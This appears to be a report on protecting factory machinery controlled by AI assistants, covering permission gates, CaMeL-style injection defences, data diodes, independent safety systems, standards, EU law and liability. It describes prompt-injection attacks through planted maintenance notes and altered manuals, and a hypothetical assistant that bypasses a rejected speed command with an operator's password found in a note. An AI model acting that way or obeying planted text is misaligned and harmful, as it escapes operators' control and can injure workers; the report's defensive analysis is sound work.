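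A physics laboratory tested a filter for model-written control code with 1,932 attack scripts and found that one stage of the filter could be evaded. In a control test, the filter approved all 631 legitimate scripts, which suggests a false refusal rate below about 0.5% for scripts of that kind. A supplier of a similar filter for factories would tell customers far more by reporting results from both tests than by listing the filter's features.

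*Device Context Protocol* (Yang, 2026) proposes similar checks for devices too small to run ordinary MCP software. A program called the Bridge sits between the model and the device and checks the model's permissions and whether each value has the right type and is in range. The device's description gives the model physical units, such as Celsius for a temperature. Some commands have a dry-run mode, in which the device returns the predicted result without acting.

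Yang tested the checks on 675 tool calls that five models produced in response to adversarial prompts about a smart lamp. In 138 calls, a model tried to reboot the lamp without permission. The Bridge refused all of these calls, while plain MCP allowed them all. This result follows from the Bridge's design, because it only compares the command with a list of permissions. The strength of this design is that the comparison gives the same answer however the model was tricked.

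Prompt injection was harder to stop. The Bridge blocked 125 of the 160 calls it produced (78%), including all seven attempts to reboot the lamp. In the other 153 calls, the model had copied the planted text into the lamp's label, and limits on the label's length and characters stopped 118 of them. Yang added these limits after an earlier round of 295 calls showed that the Bridge let such labels through. The limits raised the blocked share in that round from 30% to 50%, so the 78% does not come from an independent test of a finished design.

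The Bridge's permissions are also coarse. They can allow or forbid speed changes, for example, but can't limit how often the assistant makes them. A factory would still need the hourly and cumulative limits from the table. The lamp normally accepts any message that reaches it, so an attacker who bypasses the Bridge avoids its checks.

### Checking the source or the physics

None of the checks so far considers who wanted the command. Another family of protections does. The best-known example is CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which uses two models so that text in a document cannot become an instruction. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how it works:

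1. A planning model receives only the user's request and writes a short program listing the steps and tools needed.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads documents and extracts the information the program needs.
3. An ordinary program runs the plan and labels each value with its origin.
4. Before each tool call, it checks these labels against rules that developers have written.

A related system, Progent, checks each tool call against rules about which tools and arguments a task may use.

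*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the injection attacks in AgentDojo, a common test with simulated tasks in areas such as banking and travel. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes it as much more secure than defences that mark or repeat parts of the prompt, with a modest loss of usefulness. These results are encouraging for assistants that read maintenance notes, but the tasks involve no machinery.

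Physics-based checks test a command by its effect on the machine, whatever its source. They include the limits in the write path, ConfGuard's rule about wear and Rosenthal's simulation of the distillation column. Each family of checks misses attacks or mistakes that the other can catch.

A physical check would miss a planted maintenance note with an instruction to run line 2 at 0.45 metres per second for the rest of the shift, because the speed is in range, the change is small and the machine stays safe. With cartons 0.6 metres apart, however, the line would produce 300 fewer cartons an hour, or 2,400 fewer in an eight-hour shift. With CaMeL, if a supervisor asked only which maintenance jobs were open, the plan would contain a search and no speed command, and the note couldn't add one.

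Checking the source of a command would not catch a supervisor's own mistake. If the supervisor types "set line 2 to 0.55" when the buffer holds 18 cartons and has room for 20, the command passes because both the instruction and the number come from an authorised person. The buffer then fills in 24 seconds. A check of the machine state would block the command.

Some attacks can get past both. *CaMeLoT* explains that planted text can't change CaMeL's plan but can still alter a value that the second model extracts. Suppose the supervisor asks for the speed recommended in the manual, and someone has changed it to 0.45. The plan is legitimate and the speed is physically safe, so CaMeL would block the attack only if its rules kept numbers from that manual from reaching a setpoint. Such a strict rule would also make it harder for the assistant to use manuals.

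### Why the safety system must stay separate

All these checks run in software that can have faults or wrong settings, or that attackers can enter with stolen passwords. The safety system has to work when the checks fail, so it can't depend on the same computers, sensors or accounts. Suppose the write path lets through one in 100 dangerous commands, and the safety system fails to respond to one in 1,000. If the failures are independent, one dangerous command in 100,000 causes harm. If an attacker can use the assistant to switch off the safety system first, the figure rises to one in 100.

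Interlocks in the control software do not provide this independence. On the mirror-coating machine, the assistant's commands go through the same interlocks as commands from the operator panels, so the assistant cannot avoid rules that people have to follow. But a fault in that software could affect both the machine's controls and the interlocks.

On line 2, the assistant can receive a copy of the safety system's status so that it can check whether a guard is open. It should have no account on the safety controller, no tool for resetting or bypassing it, and no route to it through an engineering workstation. Many safety controllers also have a key switch that blocks program changes until someone turns it by hand, but the switch helps only if staff turn it back after maintenance.

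A separate safety system doesn't protect against every bad command. A change in the process can invalidate the assumptions behind a safety system even if nobody has altered it, as with the light curtain tested only at a lower belt speed. The permitted speed range therefore has to stay within the conditions that inspectors tested.

### One-way connections for assistants that only advise

An assistant that recommends maintenance does not need a write path to the machines, so the plant can physically remove it with a data diode, a device that carries data in one direction only. A typical diode has a light transmitter on the plant's side and a light receiver on the other, with no return line. Software inside the plant sends vibration readings, temperatures and alarms out through the diode, and the assistant works with a copy.

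A data diode is a much stronger barrier than a read-only setting. An engineer can change a setting in Ignition or give an account more permissions, whereas sending a command back through the diode would require new hardware. Even an attacker with complete control of the assistant can't reach a PLC through the diode.

OPC UA clients normally send a request to get a value, which is impossible across the diode's one-way link, so software on the plant's side has to collect the values and push them out. The sender gets no confirmation that they arrived. Unless the messages carry sequence numbers and timestamps, the assistant may base its advice on old readings without anyone noticing that data is missing.

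A diode also does not stop false advice, because advice gets back into the plant through the technician. The misleading work orders in the ConfGuard experiment would have reached a technician just as easily with a diode in place. A diode does not keep exported process data secret or close other connections, such as a contractor's remote access.

### What still gets through

A gate checks the machine's state once, but a setpoint stays in force until something changes it. On line 2, the gate allows a speed of 0.55 metres per second when the buffer is half full. At that speed, one extra carton accumulates every 12 seconds, so the ten free places fill in two minutes. An interlock in the PLC that slows the belt whenever the buffer is three-quarters full would prevent a jam because it keeps checking. The state can also change while a command is on its way. Giving commands a short expiry time helps,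 as does having the PLC repeat the check in the cycle in which it accepts the new value.

Lost connections create a similar problem. Penkov and colleagues point out that if the connection fails during a command, the machine may already have carried it out, so their MCP server never repeats such a command automatically. Commands that set absolute values are safer than those that make relative changes, because repeating "set the speed to 0.55" would be harmless, while repeating "raise the speed by 10%" would take line 2 from 0.55 to 0.605.

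The check of the machine's state depends on accurate sensors. At the Korean plant, one dew-point sensor reads too high, the humidity sensors are unreliable in very dry air, and a humidity reading held at 0% once triggered a cascade of stops. On the coating machine, an outdated power-supply reading hid that the coating process had not started. Another run completed every step with no mirror in the holder because no sensor could detect that it was missing. A gate can refuse to act on old or missing readings and can compare related sensors, but this won't expose an attacker who changes all the related readings consistently.

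Values within every limit can still ruin the product. Penkov and colleagues' assistant calculated the coating times correctly from the laboratory's records, and the recipe passed validation without a warning. But carbon was building up about 30% faster than the records indicated, so each pair of layers in the first two finished mirrors was about 20% too thick, when the tolerance was 3%. X-ray measurements revealed the error, and the assistant used them to reduce it to 2.26% and then 0.79%. The assistant couldn't alter these measurements because it had no access to the files that held them.

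Yang's lamp test shows how a range check can miss a bad request if the model changes the value first. When asked to set the brightness to 200%, the models mostly sent 100%. If an operator on line 2 mistyped 0.45 as 4.5 and the model sent the maximum of 0.55 instead, the check would accept it, and nobody would learn that the request had been wrong.

Stricter limits catch more of these errors but also block good commands. At the Korean plant, the permitted range of the supply-air setpoint would have let the chamber warm by about 1 °C, but the cumulative limit allowed only about 0.5 °C. The assistant therefore couldn't reach the 0.6 °C it had been asked for, though the task remained possible because the target band began at 0.3 °C. One temperature run ended after five refusals in a row because the assistant kept asking for more.

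A refusal by the gate can be dangerous if the blocked command would have started a cooling pump. Engineers need to decide in advance what happens after such a refusal, for example whether a fixed rule starts the pump or the system calls an operator. They can find many of the unnecessary refusals by running the gate on a few weeks of past operator commands before connecting an assistant.

### Switching the assistant off and running by hand

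If staff no longer trust the assistant, they should be able to disable its account at the PLC's server without its cooperation. Disabling it blocks new commands but doesn't undo old ones, so line 2 would keep running at the last speed the assistant set. Joo and Kim's test program restored the original setpoint after every run and read it back to confirm the change. A plant can do the same if it keeps a list of known-good settings that the assistant can't edit.

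Stopping a job halfway needs more preparation. On the coating machine, an abort set off a shutdown that took about 30 seconds, and an open message box could stall it until someone closed the box. When a fault paused a recipe, the gas kept flowing and no valve closed, because nobody had defined a safe state for a pause.

If only the assistant is off, the PLCs and operator screens still work, and people choose the speeds themselves. It is much worse if an intruder has also reached the supervisory system and staff have to shut that down. SANS (2026), a cybersecurity training company, asked about this in its *State of ICS/OT Security Survey*, published on 10 November. Only 15% of respondents thought they could fully sustain critical operations by hand beyond 48 hours. Of the others, 34% thought they partly could, and 40% couldn't say.

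The question was about losing central control, so the 15% does not mean that most plants would struggle without an assistant. Hinton (2026) points out in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* that seven suppliers sponsored the survey, and that several of them sell monitoring tools for industrial networks. In 2023, 56% of respondents to SANS's survey had a documented and practised plan for running with reduced or manual control. The 2023 question was different, so the two figures don't show a decline.

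Senior security managers were more confident than the practitioners who would do the work. In a separate, smaller survey, all the managers expected production to continue if attackers took over the office network, and 62% expected to rely on manual controls for a time. Yet Zorz notes that only 58% required plant managers and frontline operators to join incident exercises. Among the practitioners, 16% had never formally tested their recovery plans, according to Hinton, and 68% said that losing one or two key people would delay their response or put it at severe risk. An assistant that makes routine adjustments for several years could make plants even more dependent on those few people, because newer operators would get little practice making them.

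## What official guidance and law require

In December 2025, nine government agencies advised plants to keep a way of running without AI, but the advice is voluntary. Machine builders in the European Union have binding duties, though the strictest AI rules will probably not cover an assistant that only changes the speed of an ordinary conveyor.

### The joint guidance of December 2025

The official advice closest to the subject is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote it with Australia's cyber security centre and seven partner agencies from the US, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. Four recommendations matter most for assistants:

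1. Language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.
2. Plants should limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop.
3. Plants should push data out to the AI instead of giving it lasting access to the OT network.
4. Any process that uses AI needs a way back to ordinary automation or manual control.

The agencies use "safety" to mean protection from physical harm, so their first recommendation clearly rules out letting an assistant decide whether someone is clear of a machine. Speed changes are harder to classify. If inspectors tested line 2's light curtain only at 0.5 metres per second, running the belt at 0.6 is also a safety decision, even if the supervisor thinks of it as catching up on orders.

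The third recommendation suits an assistant that only advises on maintenance. The second matters more for an assistant that changes equipment speeds, because it needs a connection back into the plant. The agencies warn that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them. But people often approve dangerous commands, so an approval button alone is a weak way to follow this advice.

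The guidance includes a fictional plan for predicting generator failures, and the only risk it lists for wrong predictions is replacing equipment too early. It omits the more expensive error, in which the AI classifies a failing machine as healthy.

The agencies wrote the guidance for owners of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. The US government counts food production and the manufacture of metals, machinery, electrical equipment and vehicles as critical, so the guidance is also meant for many factories. Most of the advice applies to any plant with PLCs.

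A plant can make some of the advice binding by writing it into its purchase contracts. The agencies suggest that suppliers disclose which AI features a product contains and where the model runs, let the operator switch those features off, and report any sign that the AI can give improper advice.

### What binds a machine builder in the EU

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, sets the safety requirements that a machine must meet before anyone sells it or puts it into service. It applies from 20 January 2027, and the Machinery Directive remains in force until then.

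The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, was going to add separate duties for "high-risk" AI in machines from August 2027. Lawmakers changed this in July 2026 with the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, so those duties no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission has to write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They will include risk management, record-keeping, human oversight, cybersecurity and the reporting of serious incidents.

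Until standards for AI in machinery exist, builders can use the AI Act's standards to show that they comply. But European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards for high-risk AI, on quality management.

The ordinary safety requirements for machinery still apply in the meantime, as the French occupational-risk body EUROGIP notes in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). A builder has to assess the dangers of a wrong speed command whether it comes from a person, a conventional program or an assistant.

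### An assistant that can change only the belt speed

Suppose the assistant on line 2 can set the belt speed between 0.40 and 0.60 metres per second but has no access to the guards, light curtain or emergency stop. The Northern Ireland Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), which includes a UK government memorandum, explains the two conditions that make AI in machinery high-risk.

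The AI must first count as a safety component. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of automation or performance optimisation does not count, but the Omnibus makes an exception for any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety. The assistant might therefore be a safety component if it can run the machine faster than the speed at which inspectors tested the light curtain, even though it cannot change any safety function.

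The machine must also be on the Machinery Regulation's list of products that need an outside assessment. This condition holds even if the builder can avoid the assessment by following certain standards. The list includes hand-fed metal presses and several kinds of saw, but no ordinary conveyors. It also includes some machine-learning systems, but only if they ensure a safety function and have what CEMA's *The new machinery regulation is published*, from the farm machinery industry, quotes as "self-evolving behaviour".

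The assistant on line 2 would therefore probably not be high-risk, even if a wrong speed could injure someone, though the same assistant on a hand-fed press might be. The new definition is a few months old, and authorities may interpret it differently. The UK government expects relatively few machines to meet both conditions at present.

Many plants will add an assistant to a line they already own, and from January 2027 anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine takes on the builder's duties for it. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2021)202* shows that the original proposal already covered changes made "by physical or digital means". The final definition covers only changes that the builder did not plan for and that create a new hazard or increase a risk enough to require certain new protective measures. Connecting an assistant that stays within tested speeds should not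 qualify, but raising the top speed so far that the line needs new guards and a changed safety circuit probably would.

### Security under IEC 62443

Engineers also follow international standards, which become binding mainly through contracts and regulations. IEC 62443 is the main series on the security of industrial control systems. It sets separate requirements for plant owners, the integrators who connect equipment, and product suppliers.

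The owner divides the plant into zones of equipment with similar security needs and controls the connections between zones, called conduits. A risk assessment then sets a target security level for each zone. Level 1 protects against accidental or casual misuse, and Level 4 protects against skilled attackers with extensive resources. On line 2, the assistant could have its own zone, connected to the PLC by one conduit that carries only permitted commands from the assistant's own account.

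Restricting commands to approved accounts and conduits would stop many intruders, but a misled assistant would still be using an approved account and conduit, so the plant also needs a safety gate for the assistant's commands.

The EU's NIS2 directive also requires many medium-sized and large manufacturers to manage cyber risks and report significant incidents. It covers makers of food, chemicals, machinery, electronics and vehicles, among others.

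### Why a language model is hard to certify under IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is the basic standard for electronic systems that keep people safe, such as the circuit that stops a belt when someone breaks a light beam. Machine builders usually apply it through more specific standards. IEC 61508 sets four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a limit on dangerous failures. A SIL 2 function that works continuously must have fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours (about 114 years).

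To demonstrate this with 95% confidence by testing alone, an engineer would need to run the system for about three million hours without a dangerous failure. That would take 342 years on one line, or four months on 1,000 identical lines. The engineer would have to repeat the whole test if the supplier then updated the model.

Besides a low failure rate, the standard requires developers to specify what the software must do, trace each requirement through the design and code, and verify every stage. Developers can do this for a rule that stops the belt when a guard opens. But a language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, and no line of code corresponds to "never restart with someone inside". Small changes in the wording of a prompt can also change its output. The 2010 edition advises against using AI even to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

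A plant can avoid this problem by keeping the assistant out of the safety function and limiting it to belt speeds that inspectors have tested. Then only the separate safety system has to meet the standard.

ISO and IEC have begun to adapt functional safety to AI. Their technical report *ISO/IEC TR 5469* (2024) distinguishes AI that forms part of a safety function, AI that could affect one indirectly, and AI that is separated well enough to have no effect. The assistant on line 2 belongs in the second group if it can exceed the tested speed, and in the third if something independent prevents that. The report contains no requirements that a product could be certified against, but in 2025 ISO and IEC were drafting the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series of specifications to add them. In December 2025, CISA and its partners warned that most international AI standards were still designed for office and business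 systems.

### When an agent goes beyond its instructions

Standards and legal requirements mostly apply before something goes wrong. In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for handling incidents. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI in general.) The practices are mainly for companies that train or test highly capable agents, though they may also apply to companies that use such agents. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, describes the practices as the federal government's most detailed security guidance for the isolated environments used in AI tests.

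The agencies define a control incident as an agent taking significant, uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's rules or controls. One of their examples is an agent that manipulates physical equipment without authorisation.

Suppose the gate on line 2 rejects a command to set the speed to 0.60, and the assistant sends the command anyway with an operator's password it found in a maintenance note. If nobody told the assistant to do this, the event is a control incident. If an attacker had planted an instruction in the note, the agencies would treat the action as instructed, and the event would be an ordinary cyberattack. Staff may not know which it is for hours, so they need a response that works for both.

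The table shows how a plant might apply the five stages to this invented case.

| Stage | What the practices cover | What staff could do on line 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Technical controls, staff readiness | Decide who may disable the assistant's account, and practise doing it |
| Detect | Monitoring, and protecting the monitors | Look for speed changes in the PLC's log that are missing from the gate's log |
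| Respond | Collecting evidence, stopping the activity | Disable both accounts, restore a known safe speed, and save the chat, tool calls and logs |
| Recover | Checking and strengthening containment | Remove passwords from notes, block the second route and test the gate before reconnecting the assistant |
| Report | Affected parties, government, the public | Tell the workers, the integrator and the suppliers, and check which authorities to notify |

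Some of the advice is hard to apply in a factory. The agencies recommend single-use infrastructure where possible, but a factory can't replace a PLC after each task. A plant may also have to keep its cooling pumps running when it disables the assistant, whereas a laboratory can usually shut down a whole test environment at once. The agencies recommend using AI to attack the controls only where its actions could not harm critical systems, which for a plant means using a simulator or a spare PLC.

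A factory could also be the victim of an agent that escaped from another company's tests. The practices include coordination with affected parties but are addressed to the company running the agent. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed.

### Who answers for the damage

CISA and its partners write that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety. An injured worker or an insurer also needs to know which people are responsible, and that depends on national law, the contracts and what failed. The table gives a likely starting point for identifying them.

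| Company | When it would probably be responsible |
|---|---|
| Plant operator | It allowed speeds that inspectors had never tested, or left a known fault unrepaired |
| Integrator | It gave the assistant an operator's login or left out the safety gate in the contract |
| Machine builder | The machine lacked a necessary protection, or the builder sold a faulty assistant as part of it |
| Model supplier | A defect in the model caused the harm, and the plant was using the model as intended |

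Several companies can share responsibility. In many countries, statutory accident insurance pays the injured worker first and largely replaces a claim against the employer.

New EU rules on product liability cover products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. They treat software, including AI, as a product, and an injured person doesn't have to prove negligence. A court may presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. However, the rules exclude damage to property used only for business. If the assistant damages a labelling machine or stops production, the plant has to rely mainly on its contracts and insurance. Software contracts often cap what the supplier will pay.

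The model supplier may be the hardest party to hold responsible. If a model follows a planted note, the supplier can argue that the factory should have filtered the note or checked the command, and the factory can argue that the model should have ignored the note. No accident with a factory assistant is publicly known, so courts have had little chance to decide such a dispute. Both sides would need the gate's log as evidence.

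### Are the present rules enough?

There is a good case that existing law is enough, at least for protecting people from machines. A belt moving at 0.60 metres per second is equally dangerous whether a person or a language model chose the speed, and the law already requires protection against that danger. Separate AI rules could make builders document the same risk twice. The Omnibus also removed no high-risk duties from machines already in use, because those duties had not yet started to apply.

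Writing for European trade unions in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) argue that standards can't create protections missing from the law, and that the Commission should act well before August 2028. They give the invented example of a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person and never brakes, with no record of whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault.

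Their argument is strongest for AI that performs a safety function, as in the forklift. The bigger problem for the assistant on line 2 is that the new requirements may never apply to it, even after 2028. They are also unlikely to cover an assistant that only writes work orders, because it is not a component of the machine. Yet if such an assistant gives false advice, a failing part could stay in place until it injures someone.

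For high-risk products other than machinery, the AI Act requires model and tool suppliers to agree in writing to give the system's maker the information and technical access it needs. The Omnibus does not list this duty among those the Commission must carry over to machinery. Suppliers of general-purpose models must still give some documentation to companies that build on them, but a small machine builder would have to negotiate for anything more.

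The duty to report serious incidents has a similar gap, because it will carry over only for high-risk AI. If the assistant on line 2 wrongly stopped the belt ten times a month, the plant would probably not have to tell any authority, and regulators would have little evidence for deciding whether such assistants need stricter rules.
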